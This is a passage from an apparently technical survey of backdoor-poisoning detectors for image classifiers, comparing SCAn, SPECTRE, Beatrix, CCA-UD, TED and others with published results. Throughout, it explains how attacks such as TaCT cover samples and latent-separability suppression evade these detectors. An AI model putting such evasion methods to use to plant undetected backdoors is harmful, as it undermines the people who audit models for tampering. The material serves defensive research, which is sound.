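Tang and colleagues' face dataset contains an exception to shared variation. Classes for people with both baby and adult photographs had higher J* values than other clean classes, though still well below those of contaminated classes. Two natural groups within a class can therefore resemble poisoning.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the same two assumptions, normal distributions and one shared covariance, on image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The paper studies how to recognise images unlike the training data, where these assumptions matter for similar reasons. Müller and Hein scored how far the variance of individual classes departs from the shared variance, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. The score was 0.26 for a SwinV2 network and 0.24 for a DeiT3 network, but only 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with a particular combination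 of data augmentation and regularisation. SwinV2 and DeiT3 also produced far more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Scaling every representation to length 1 reduced the score to 0.12 for SwinV2 and 0.15 for DeiT3.

Unequal variance between classes directly affects SCAn's scores. In the worked example, a clean class with twice the shared variance would score about 127 instead of 64, just below the limit of 138. If many classes varied this much, the MAD would grow and a poisoned class would need a higher score to raise an alarm.

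The assumption of a normal distribution matters less. Ma and colleagues tested individual features and found that about 60% were not normally distributed. This isn't surprising, since the last hidden layer of Tang and colleagues' GTSRB network replaces negative values with zero, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. But SCAn doesn't compare J with the value a normal distribution predicts. If every clean class has the same non-normal shape, the median of J reflects that shape, and a contaminated class can still stand out. The shape causes more trouble when it differs between classes, or when poisoned images differ from clean ones in spread but not in mean, which J can't detect because it measures only the distance between two means.

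### Independent tests disagree

SCAn found all the poison in Qi and colleagues' test of a source-specific attack, but other researchers got worse results. In *PiDAn* (2022), SCAn identified contaminated classes about as well as that paper's own detector but flagged many more clean ones. Within the contaminated classes, it found only around 60% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged around 40% of the clean ones. This is similar to the worked example with poison at 3 units, where J is suspiciously high but the groups are badly mixed. SCAn also took 11.2 hours to process the ImageNet data.

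Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, gave SCAn 30 clean images per class and found the opposite pattern. SCAn failed to identify the contaminated class in seven of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, three of nine on CIFAR-100 and three of nine on Tiny ImageNet. Whenever it identified the class, it caught 90% to 100% of the poison, with a false positive rate of 0.00%. It missed Tang and colleagues' own source-specific attack on all three datasets, and it also missed an ordinary patch trigger on CIFAR-10.

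SCAn may have failed more often on CIFAR-10 because it had fewer clean images from which to estimate S_ε. It combines the clean images from all classes, so thirty per class gives 300 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 3,000 for CIFAR-100's 100 classes. The poisoned images also made up a smaller share of their class in CIFAR-10. One attack, whose trigger slightly reduces the precision of an image's colours, used 500 poisoned images on each dataset. SCAn missed the poisoned class in CIFAR-10, which had about 5,000 clean images, but found 98.8% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-100, where the class had about 500 clean images.

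## Later distribution-based detectors and the assumptions they swap

Later detectors drop some of SCAn's assumptions, such as that clean images are available or that every class varies in the same way, and some older ones from Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. Each adds an assumption of its own.

### SPECTRE: estimating clean variation from poisoned data

SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, addresses the weakness they found in Spectral Signatures. It rescales the representations so that the gap between clean and poisoned images has to be large only relative to the variance along that gap. SCAn does the same rescaling with a clean set and one covariance matrix for all classes. SPECTRE needs neither, because it estimates the clean covariance from the suspect class.

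The class from the discussion of SCAn, with 90 clean images and ten poisoned ones, shows the effect in two dimensions. Lighting varies along the first coordinate with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation along the second coordinate is 1, and the poisoned images lie 4 units from the clean ones in that direction. If both groups have the same spread, the gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² = 1.44 to the variance along the second coordinate.

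| Representations | Variance along lighting | Variance along the poison's direction | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 2.44 | Lighting |
| Rescaled by the clean images' covariance | 1 | 2.44 | The poison's |
| Rescaled by the whole class's covariance | 1 | 1 | None |

In the original data, Spectral Signatures would score images along the lighting direction, where clean and poisoned images both average a score of 25. Dividing each coordinate by its clean standard deviation (whitening) makes the poison's direction the leading one. Along that direction, the average squared distance from the clean mean is 1 for clean images and 17 for poisoned ones.

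The last row of the table shows why the covariance estimate has to exclude the poison's influence: otherwise the rescaling removes the evidence of poisoning, as it can when poison gets into SCAn's clean set. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a high-dimensional example of this problem, in which the leading direction can be almost perpendicular to the poison's without whitening and is random after whitening with the ordinary covariance.

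SPECTRE therefore works as follows:

1. Keep only the *k* directions in which the class varies most.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance with a robust estimator, which stays accurate even if a small share of the points is arbitrary.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Give each whitened image *h* a quantum entropy (QUE) score.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images and retrain, as in Spectral Signatures.

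The QUE score is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

where Σ̃ is the average of hhᵀ over the class. At α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the leading direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which in the example puts 98% of the weight on the poison's direction. A compromise is useful because an attacker can spread the poison over several directions, for instance by marking different groups of training images with different pixels and using all the pixels together in the attack.

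The next table shows how many poisoned CIFAR-10 images Hayase and colleagues removed with each kind of whitening. All three versions use QUE scores.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel, 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel, 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Wave pattern, 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
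| Wave pattern, 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Wave pattern, 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

After retraining, no pixel or wave attack succeeded on more than 0.4% of triggered images, including the attacks that split the trigger.

In exchange, SPECTRE assumes that clean representations are close to normally distributed and that the defender can bound the amount of poison. The theory behind its robust estimator also requires on the order of k²/ε² images, where *k* is the number of directions and ε is the poison's share. With 20 directions and 5% poison, that is 160,000 images before constants and logarithmic factors, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000. SPECTRE's good results are therefore empirical rather than guaranteed by the theory, and they depend heavily on *k*. With *k* fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed none of the poison in its worst test, and with *k* fixed at 100 it removed 4%. Hayase and colleagues instead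 try many values of *k* and keep the one with the highest average QUE score, which raised the worst result to 87%.

They choose the target label in the same way, and the choice was right for every attack with a success rate above 33%. Unlike Spectral Signatures, this avoids needlessly removing samples from the other classes. But the procedure returns only one label, so poisoned samples with a second target label would stay in the training set.

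*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled data, a few synthetic images compressed from a large training set. SPECTRE separated the poison on some datasets but not on CIFAR-10, possibly in part because it had so few images from which to estimate a covariance.

### Beatrix: features that occur together

Whitening can't help if the clean and poisoned means coincide. Ma and colleagues found that the means nearly coincide when a generator network makes a different trigger for each image. Their detector, Beatrix, uses information about which features occur together.

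A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each showing where in the image it detected some pattern. For every pair of maps, Beatrix multiplies their values position by position and adds up the products, and these sums form a Gram matrix. Suppose one map responds to red and another to curved edges, and each has four positions. In clean images, both maps have the value 1 in the same two positions and 0 elsewhere, so their Gram entry is 2. In a poisoned image, each map still has the value 1 in two positions, but the two maps' positions don't overlap, so the entry is 0. Both maps average 0.5 in either case, so a detector that used only the averages would find no difference.

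Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, in which it raises the activations to a power before multiplying them and takes the corresponding root of the sum. This gives strong activations more weight. Ma and colleagues used orders up to four in most tests, because higher ones took longer to compute and didn't improve detection.

For each class, the defender takes about 30 clean images and finds the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) of every Gram entry. Values within ten MADs of the median count as normal. An image's score is the average relative amount by which its entries fall outside their normal ranges. The defender sets the alarm threshold at a percentile of clean images' scores. Treating each entry separately avoids the large covariance matrix that SCAn has to estimate and invert.

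Beatrix decides whether a class contains poison by comparing the images it flagged in that class with the rest. It uses a kernel two-sample test, which can detect differences in the shape of two distributions as well as in their means. A class is suspicious if its test result is an outlier among all the classes.

In the main test, Ma and colleagues trained 43 backdoored networks on GTSRB, one for each possible target class, with a different trigger for every image. Beatrix identified 41 of the target classes (95.3%) with six false alarms (87.2% precision), while SCAn identified 19 with 41 false alarms. With ordinary fixed triggers the two detectors were almost equal, with F1 scores of 96.8% and 96.2%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the attacks Beatrix was built for. Beatrix also benefited from not assuming a normal distribution. When the researchers replaced its kernel test with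 one that assumes normality, the F1 score fell from 91.1% to 75.0% on GTSRB, and from 90.9% to 15.4% on the ten CIFAR-10 networks.

Beatrix needs clean images of every class and access to the feature maps, and it assumes that a trigger disturbs the normal correlations between features. An attacker who controls training can work against that assumption by adding a penalty that pulls the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of the target class. Ma and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10. With a weak penalty, Beatrix caught 87.2% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%. A stronger penalty reduced this to 51.7%, while the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time and accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. Ma and colleagues emphasise the strongest useful setting, which cut detection to 14.0% but reduced accuracy to 69.5%. The middle setting is more worrying,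 since many attackers would accept losing about three points of accuracy.

### CCA-UD: dominance returns

Activation Clustering and SCAn split every class into exactly two groups. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) removes this restriction. Its detector, CCA-UD, infers the number of clusters from the data, then tests how each cluster affects the classification of images from other classes.

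1. Reduce the representations of one class to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Cluster the points with DBSCAN, which joins up dense regions. Treat any isolated points as poison.
3. Return to the full representations and subtract the mean of the class's trusted images from the mean of each cluster. Call the difference β.
4. Add β to the representations of clean images from all other classes, and set any negative values to zero.
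5. Count how many of these altered representations the output layer assigns to the class under inspection, and flag the cluster if the share is above a threshold.

Steps 4 and 5 test for dominance as SentiNet does, but they use a suspicious vector instead of a suspicious region. Guo and colleagues describe this "general misclassification behaviour" as the trace that all their backdoors share.

They don't require β to change the class of many images, though. They set the threshold so that about 5% of clean validation images raise an alarm. With this threshold, they flagged a cluster if β moved just 2% of the other images into the class on CIFAR-10, or 5% on a face dataset. A β that affected only one of nine other classes could easily exceed that.

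The test still requires the trigger to add something that the output layer treats as evidence for the target class, which doesn't happen in the toy example with three kinds of sign. Poisoned stop signs there lie around (6, 0) and clean speed-limit signs around (10, 0), so β, the deviation from the target class, is (−4, 0). Adding β to a clean stop sign or warning sign doesn't move it closer to the speed-limit class, so CCA-UD would find the poisoned cluster but classify it as clean. The test fails because β combines the trigger with whatever remains of the source class, and here those remains outweigh the trigger. Guo and colleagues expect real networks to learn the trigger as a distinct feature of the target class, in which case β will usually contain it.

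The MNIST tests of CCA-UD used 16 different poison shares, up to 55% of the target class, and each digit in turn as the target. For a small patch with false labels, CCA-UD reached a true positive rate of 98.3% at a false positive rate of 5.1%. CCA-UD, which does not assume that the smaller group is the poison, kept working when poison made up more than half of the class, whereas Activation Clustering and SCAn ranked clean images as the suspicious ones.

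Guo and colleagues also got good results against a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10. But they describe no cover samples for it, and Tang and colleagues' measurements show that without cover samples, a trigger can take effect well beyond its source class. The result may therefore be limited evidence about triggers that really work on only one class.

CCA-UD needs a set of clean images (100 per class in most of these tests), and the poisoned images must form their own dense region after the reduction to two dimensions. If DBSCAN merges ten poisoned images with 90 clean ones, β falls to a tenth of its size. But the method seems to tolerate very large representations. On a clothing dataset where each image had 9,216 features, CCA-UD had an AUROC of 0.997 and Beatrix only 0.519. Guo and colleagues attribute Beatrix's failure to the number of features, which is plausible, but they didn't test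 the same attack with fewer features.

### TED: following an image through the layers

The detectors described so far usually examine one layer, so an attacker can largely defeat them by making poisoned samples look normal there. Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), published in 2024, follows an image through the whole network. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and improves on it.

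At each layer, TED sorts a set of clean images by their distance from the incoming image and records the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the predicted class. If the network classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed limit, the closest images in the early layers will probably be stop signs, and a speed-limit sign may not come first until the last layer. The ranks over four layers could be 60, 45, 20 and 1, compared with 3, 2, 1 and 1 for a real speed-limit sign. An outlier detector trained on the rank sequences of clean images then flags inputs with unusual sequences.

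TED therefore doesn't require poison to stand apart in any particular layer. Ranks also don't depend on the scale of the distances, and TED makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It does assume that a triggered image starts near its true class and moves away from it through the layers, along a path that differs from a clean image's. TED measures the length of this path by adding up the changes in rank from layer to layer. In the example, the total is 59 for the stickered sign and 2 for the genuine one.

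The original TED trains one outlier detector on clean images of all classes. That makes its idea of a normal journey very broad, because some classes are harder to recognise in early layers than others. A triggered image can pass if its ranks would be ordinary for any class, even one that has nothing to do with the attack. TED-LaST makes two changes:

- **A separate detector for each class.** It compares an image only with clean images that the network assigns to the same class.
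- **A weight for each layer.** It links every image to its nearest neighbours at that layer and measures how often the links stay within the class, compared with what random links would give. Layers that separate the class well get more weight. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so the layer with the poorest separation drops out entirely.

Mo and colleagues tested TED and TED-LaST on two attacks by Qi and colleagues that suppress latent separability. They used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images per attack and gave the defender 200 clean images of each class. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST raised the F1 score from 69.4% to 93.7% for the attack with a blended trigger and from 79.3% to 92.9% for the attack with patches. TED missed about 43% of the blended triggers, while TED-LaST missed about 7%. On GTSRB, TED already scored 95.4% on the blended trigger, and the large improvement was for patches, from 60.1%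 to 98.0%.

These scores come from test sets in which half of the images carry a trigger. Mo and colleagues aim for a false positive rate of 5%, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms for the car that reads 100,000 signs. The attackers in their experiments change only the training data. Someone who controls the training process could try to make triggered images resemble the target class at every layer, much as Ma and colleagues did with Gram matrices. That would probably be harder than hiding in one layer, but the experiments don't show how much harder.

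### Removing a class's ordinary features

A defender who has only a finished model has no poisoned images to cluster or rank. Some detectors therefore search for inputs that the network assigns to a class unusually easily. For each class, MMBD searches for the input with the largest margin, which is the difference between that class's score and the next highest score. It raises an alarm if one class has a much larger margin than the others. A class with very distinctive ordinary features can also have a large margin, which can cause a false alarm.

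*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) introduces class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), an addition to existing detectors that suppresses those ordinary features during the search. As a linear example, suppose the ordinary features of class A lie along the first of three axes, those of class B along the second, and a trigger for class B along the third. The output layer scores A with the weights (10, 0, 0) and B with (0, 6, 3). Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 10 for A and √45, or about 6.7, for B, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search for each class must stay perpendicular to that class's ordinary features, the highest scores are 0 for A and 3 for B.

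In a real network, the training images of a class may span every direction in representation space, leaving no direction outside their span to search. The defender also doesn't have those images. CSO instead uses a small set of clean images and a softer constraint. For each class, it learns a mask that weights every feature between 0 and 1, so that the network can recognise the class from the weighted features but not from the remainder. It then penalises candidate inputs whose representations point in a similar direction to the masked representations of the clean images.

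Yang and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each attack, five times each, with about the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a working backdoor. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target class. For a patch trigger with one source class, CSO used ten clean images per class and raised MMBD's detection rate from 66% to 96% and the share of clean networks that passed from 86% to 96%. For a trigger that slightly warps the image, the detection rate rose only from 0% to 20%.

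CSO relies on a form of separability, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the network represents the backdoor and the ordinary features of the target class differently enough for the defender to suppress one and keep the other. Yang and colleagues tried to break this assumption by using random pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. Detection still worked in at least 90% of trials. With the most visible trigger, the triggered images were almost as similar to clean dogs as clean dogs were to each other (0.64 against 0.67). But this comparison covers only the features that the mask selects as typical of dogs. The trigger may have left a clear trace in the other features, so the experiment doesn't show that CSO works without separability.

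A later paper, *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026), applies the idea to an attack without a trigger. The attacker adds images of an undeclared class and labels them as a known one, for example aeroplanes labelled as birds in a network that has no aeroplane class. The defender searches for an input that the network classifies confidently even though it resembles none of the known classes. This version assumes that a clean network has no such inputs, or at least that they are harder to find.

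Yang and colleagues tested 90 attacked and ten clean networks on each of two datasets. Their method's AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a ten-class subset of TinyImageNet, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for MMBD. With so few clean networks, these figures are imprecise. The inputs found by the search also gave some idea of what the attacker had hidden. When the undeclared class was aeroplanes, they often contained cross shapes resembling a fuselage and wings.

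## What happens when the trigger works on only one class

Poisoning a single class of traffic signs made the trigger work on more than half of all signs. An attacker who cares only about stop signs gains nothing when the trigger works on other signs, and this wider effect helps STRIP and SentiNet detect the attack. Tang and colleagues therefore designed the targeted contamination attack (TaCT), which trains the network to ignore the trigger on every class except the source class.

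### Cover samples

As in an ordinary attack, the attacker puts the sticker on stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The attacker also puts it on some signs from other classes, such as warning signs, but keeps their correct labels. A network that learned "sticker means speed limit" would misclassify these extra images, called cover samples, so it has to learn that the sticker means speed limit only when it appears with the features of a stop sign.

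Tang and colleagues tested how many cover samples the attack needs on GTSRB. The attack images came from one source class and made up 2% of the training data.

| Cover samples (share of data) | Attack success rate | Misclassification outside the source class |
|---|---|---|
| 39 (0.1%) | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 78 (0.2%) | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 157 (0.4%) | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| 235 (0.6%) | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 392 (1.0%) | 98.0% | 4.7% |

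Without cover samples, a similar number of poisoned images from one class gave a global misclassification rate of about 60%. The 39 correctly labelled cover samples therefore removed most of the trigger's dominance, while the attack still worked on nearly every image from the source class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 96.0% and 96.9%, against 96.4% for an untampered network.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why attackers might not bother with source-specific backdoors. First, someone who wants to fool a network on particular inputs could use adversarial examples, which require no tampering with the training. Second, when several participants train a model jointly, an attacker may have no access to the other classes' data and so can't add cover samples. The second reason is a real restriction, but the first is less convincing for the stop sign, because a sticker that works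 on every stop sign is much more convenient than a new adversarial pattern for each one.

### Where the signal goes

If SentiNet pastes the trigger onto 100 clean images drawn equally from 43 classes, about 60 would change to the target class when the attacker used no cover samples. With 1% cover samples, about 7 would change, most of them images from outside the source class that the trigger still causes the model to misclassify. An ordinary piece of a traffic sign can easily change 7 images, so SentiNet can no longer use the count to identify an attack.

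STRIP blends the input with a second photograph, which usually comes from a class on which the trigger doesn't work. The second photograph also obscures the stop-sign features that the backdoor now needs. The network therefore becomes uncertain about the blends, as it is when the input is clean.

Activation Clustering doesn't test dominance, so a trigger that works on only one class affects it less directly. The network can no longer fit the training data by giving every image with a sticker one strong signal for "speed limit", which may shrink the gap between poisoned and clean images. When Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along its two most variable directions, the poisoned and clean images were separate after an ordinary attack but mixed together after TaCT.

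That plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be far apart in the other 510 dimensions. SCAn detects the poisoned samples from the same representations, which would be impossible if the groups coincided. Chen and colleagues' argument for Activation Clustering also predicts some separation, since a network that relies on stop-sign features to apply the backdoor has to keep them in the representation. TaCT clearly breaks trigger dominance but only weakens latent separability.

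### False positive rates with and without cover samples

Tang and colleagues compared the detectors on both kinds of attack. To test the offline detectors on GTSRB, they trained 1,376 networks with TaCT, covering all 43 target classes with 32 combinations of trigger and position. Each training set contained 800 attack images from one source class and 400 cover samples from two other classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained 320 networks, each with 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover samples from three classes. They tested STRIP and SentiNet on 4,000 images, half of them with triggers.

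The table gives each detector's false positive rate when it catches 95% of the poisoned items. The items are classes for Activation Clustering and offline SCAn, and single images for STRIP and SentiNet.

| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary attack | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
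| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn, offline | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

A detector that flagged items at random would have a false positive rate of 95% here, so STRIP, SentiNet and Activation Clustering are only slightly better than guessing on GTSRB. STRIP would raise about 75,000 false alarms in the car that reads 100,000 signs.

SentiNet did poorly against a trigger that works on only one class, even though Tang and colleagues assumed that it had already located the trigger exactly. The heat maps that caused trouble in Chou and colleagues' road-sign test therefore can't be the reason it did poorly.

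STRIP and Activation Clustering look better on CIFAR-10, but if the defender wants to catch 99% of the poisoned items, STRIP's false positive rate rises sharply to 71.8% and Activation Clustering's to 47.8%. SCAn's offline rates don't change.

### The number of classes matters for STRIP

Tang and colleagues attribute STRIP's better result on CIFAR-10 to the dataset having fewer classes. A randomly chosen second photograph comes from the source class about one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in 43 on GTSRB.

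A rough estimate of the effect assumes that a blend keeps the backdoor only if the second photograph comes from a source class, that such a blend has zero entropy, and that all other blends have the same entropy as those of a clean image. The triggered image's score is then lower than the clean average by a percentage equal to the percentage of photographs that come from source classes. The table applies this to the mean clean scores from STRIP's original tests, which were 0.53 on GTSRB and 0.97 on CIFAR-10.

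| Source classes | Source-class photographs per 100 blends | Expected fall in the score | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 43 (GTSRB) | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 7 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 70 | 0.68 | 2.3 |

With one source class, the score falls by only 0.3 standard deviations of the clean scores. A fall that small would give STRIP a false positive rate of about 91% on CIFAR-10, but its actual rate is 21.6%. STRIP probably does better because every blend still contains the original stop sign, so the backdoor sometimes works even when the second photograph shows something else.

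The last row describes a test that Gao and colleagues ran on STRIP, their own detector. They planted a CIFAR-10 backdoor with seven source classes, from aeroplanes to frogs, and horses as the target. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the source classes, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The STRIP scores of clean and triggered images still had visibly different distributions, which seems to contradict the results for TaCT.

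The two results are compatible because this trigger was still dominant. Its misclassification rate averages about 80% over the nine classes other than horses, far above the rates for TaCT. Only ships and trucks could provide a second photograph from a class on which the trigger usually failed. Gao and colleagues didn't present the test as a success. They wrote that a defender with some triggered images might be able to use the difference, but under their threat model the defender has none, and they left source-specific triggers to future work.

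Tang and colleagues also tried a version of STRIP that knows the source class and blends each input only with images from that class. When it again caught 95% of triggered images, its false positive rate was 54.2% on GTSRB and 11.3% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the remaining errors to the blending, which destroys some of the source-class features that the backdoor needs.

On CIFAR-10, clean images from the source class may also contribute. Such an image should produce confident predictions when the second photograph shows the same kind of object, so STRIP would flag it. If the clean test images came equally from all ten classes, these images alone could account for up to 10 of the 11.3 percentage points. The same effect can't explain much of the 54.2% on GTSRB, where a typical class contains only about 2% of the images.

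In practice the defender doesn't know the source class. Trying each class in turn would multiply both the computation and the opportunities for a false alarm.

### Neural Cleanse and the 50% mark

Neural Cleanse is a separate check on the role of trigger dominance. It searches for the smallest pattern that sends all inputs to one class. In the earlier experiment, its signal appeared once the global misclassification rate reached about 50%. TaCT's rates are far below that, so Neural Cleanse should miss the attack.

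On the 1,376 GTSRB networks, Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of the target labels (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 clean labels (5.4%), so the defender could learn almost nothing from an alarm about which label was the target.

The 50% figure is rough. Tang and colleagues counted a pattern as an outlier when its size fell below the first quartile for the other classes, but a quarter of clean classes fall below that line by definition. Neural Cleanse's usual alarm rule is stricter, so a trigger might have to be more dominant to set it off. The conclusion about TaCT still holds because its misclassification rate outside the source class is at most 12.1% in the tests with different numbers of cover samples.

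A defender could instead search for a pattern that makes the network misclassify one particular class as another. Neural Cleanse suggests that a divide-and-conquer search could limit the extra work to the order of N log N runs for N classes. Tang and colleagues argue that TaCT would force the defender to test every pair, because searching larger groups of classes is too unreliable. That means 1,806 pairs for GTSRB and nearly a million for a network with 1,000 classes.

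### How far to trust the comparison

The same team designed SCAn and TaCT and ran the comparison, so independent evidence matters. Ma and colleagues provide some for ordinary attacks. On GTSRB with fixed triggers, STRIP caught 86.7% of triggered images and SentiNet 91.5%, with false positive rates of about 2% and 4% (calculated from the reported precision). Activation Clustering identified 96.5% of target classes. These results are a little worse than those in the SCAn team's comparison, but they confirm that all three detectors work well when the trigger is dominant.

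The amounts of poison used favoured SCAn. An average GTSRB class has about 912 training images, so after 800 attack images are added, about 47% of the class is poisoned. That is close to 50%, where SCAn's test statistic J is largest for a given distance between the groups.

The test of Activation Clustering used only the silhouette score. The retraining test, which was more reliable in Chen and colleagues' experiments, might have identified more of the poisoned classes.

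Tang and colleagues omit their results for Spectral Signatures for lack of space. They call it a special version of Activation Clustering that uses two principal components and conclude that it must fail too. But the original Spectral Signatures method uses only one direction, and Hayase and colleagues' tests showed that the two methods can fail under different conditions.

### Independent tests change the ranking

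Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested TaCT with much less poison. They used 0.3% attack images on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on GTSRB, with equal numbers of cover samples from two classes. The next table shows the average share of poisoned training images each detector found over three runs, with an ordinary patch attack for comparison.

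| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary patch | CIFAR-10, TaCT | GTSRB, ordinary patch | GTSRB, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 100% | 50.7% | 99.7% | 35.9% |
| SentiNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% | 0% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 100% | 25.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| SCAn | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 0% |

Consistent with the original comparison, STRIP is much less effective on both datasets and does worse on the one with more classes, even with a false positive rate of about 10%. After Qi and colleagues removed the flagged images, which included half of the poison, and retrained the model, the CIFAR-10 attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time.

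SentiNet's perfect score on CIFAR-10 is surprising because it failed there in the original comparison. It was given the exact position of the trigger both times. The choice of cover classes may explain the score. The source class was cars and the cover samples were dogs and horses, so a network could fit the training data by learning that the trigger works on anything that isn't an animal. The trigger might then still work on ships, trucks and aeroplanes, which would be enough for SentiNet to detect it. On GTSRB, the same class numbers refer to speed limits of 30, 80 and 100 km/h. The network had to distinguish signs that differ only in their digits, so it probably learned a narrower rule. Misclassification rates for each class would show whether this explanation is right.

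SentiNet found an average of 22.1% of the poison on GTSRB over three runs. The standard deviation was 38.2 percentage points, which means that SentiNet found about two thirds of the poison in one run and almost none in the other two.

The results for Spectral Signatures show that the argument by analogy was hasty. On GTSRB, the method removed nearly all of the poisoned samples, and retraining reduced the attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.2%, but it also discarded 25.3% of the clean data. On CIFAR-10, it removed only a quarter of the poisoned samples on average, and the attack still worked.

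SCAn found all of the poison on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10, even though Qi and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold from 7.39 to about 2.72. The share of poison in the target class may explain the difference. SCAn separates clean from poisoned images only if that split gives a higher J than dividing the class along its ordinary variation. The table shows estimates of how far apart the two groups must be for this to happen, in standard deviations of ordinary variation. The estimates use the one-dimensional example from the discussion of SCAn and an average GTSRB class.

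| Test of TaCT | Poison's share of the target class | Required distance | SCAn's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, GTSRB | 47% | 1.6 | Almost perfect |
| Tang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17% | 2.1 | Perfect |
| Qi and colleagues, GTSRB | 18% | 2.1 | Found all poison |
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 4.7 | Found none |

SCAn failed in the one test that required a much larger distance between the groups. The number of attack images can't fully explain this, because Qi and colleagues' paper on latent separability also used 150 on CIFAR-10, and there SCAn found all of them. That experiment used a much smaller network (ResNet-20 instead of ResNet-18), and the choice of network can change how far apart the groups are. SCAn also missed TaCT on all three datasets in the *SCR* paper's tests, so a defender can't rely on it to detect the attack.

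The same paper on latent separability supports the view that TaCT leaves the clean and poisoned groups partly distinct. Qi and colleagues calculated a silhouette score of 0.29 for TaCT and 0.47 for an ordinary patch, using the true clean and poisoned groups. They found a notable separation when they trained the network with standard data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images, such as flipped or cropped ones. Spectral Signatures removed 62.9% of the poison in that test, but the attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time after retraining.

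Activation Clustering's average of 33.1% in the same test probably means that it found nearly all of the poison in one run and none in the other two. The attack success rate after retraining averaged 65.2%, which is about what would result if the attack failed completely in one run and succeeded completely in the other two.

In the larger comparison, SPECTRE showed the opposite pattern to SCAn. It had a perfect result on CIFAR-10 but found none of the poison on GTSRB. This is plausible because SPECTRE estimates clean variation better when a class has thousands of images and a small share of poison, while SCAn benefits when the poison's share is large.

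The attack has a weakness too, since the trigger still activates the backdoor on some images from other classes. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes CASSOCK, a 2023 attack meant to fix this weakness in earlier source-specific attacks, as well as their vulnerability to detection by SCAn. CASSOCK changes the transparency and content of the triggers in the poisoned images and the cover samples.

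## What happens when poisoned and clean samples look alike inside the model, or the trigger changes form

TaCT makes a trigger work on only one class, but its poisoned images usually stay at least partly distinguishable from clean ones inside the network. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE all depend on that difference. Qi and colleagues investigated whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data could remove it.

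They first checked how common latent separability is. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with six existing backdoor attacks, using 150 poisoned images for each, and plotted the representations of the target class. Poisoned and clean images formed visibly separate groups every time. The same happened with three more attacks, whose triggers imitate a reflection, warp the image slightly or add a wave pattern.

They then designed two attacks to break the assumption. Both use cover samples chosen at random from all classes. Under TaCT, the network can fit the training data with a simple rule, that the sticker changes the label only on stop signs. Random cover samples rule this out because two stop signs with the same sticker may have different labels, so the network has to rely on a mixture of the trigger and small details of each image. Cover samples also make the attack less successful. To recover some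 of that loss, the attacker uses a weaker and more varied trigger in the training data than in the attack itself.

The table shows the share of poisoned images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs. The silhouette score measures how distinct the true clean and poisoned groups are.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, no defence | Silhouette score | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
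|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
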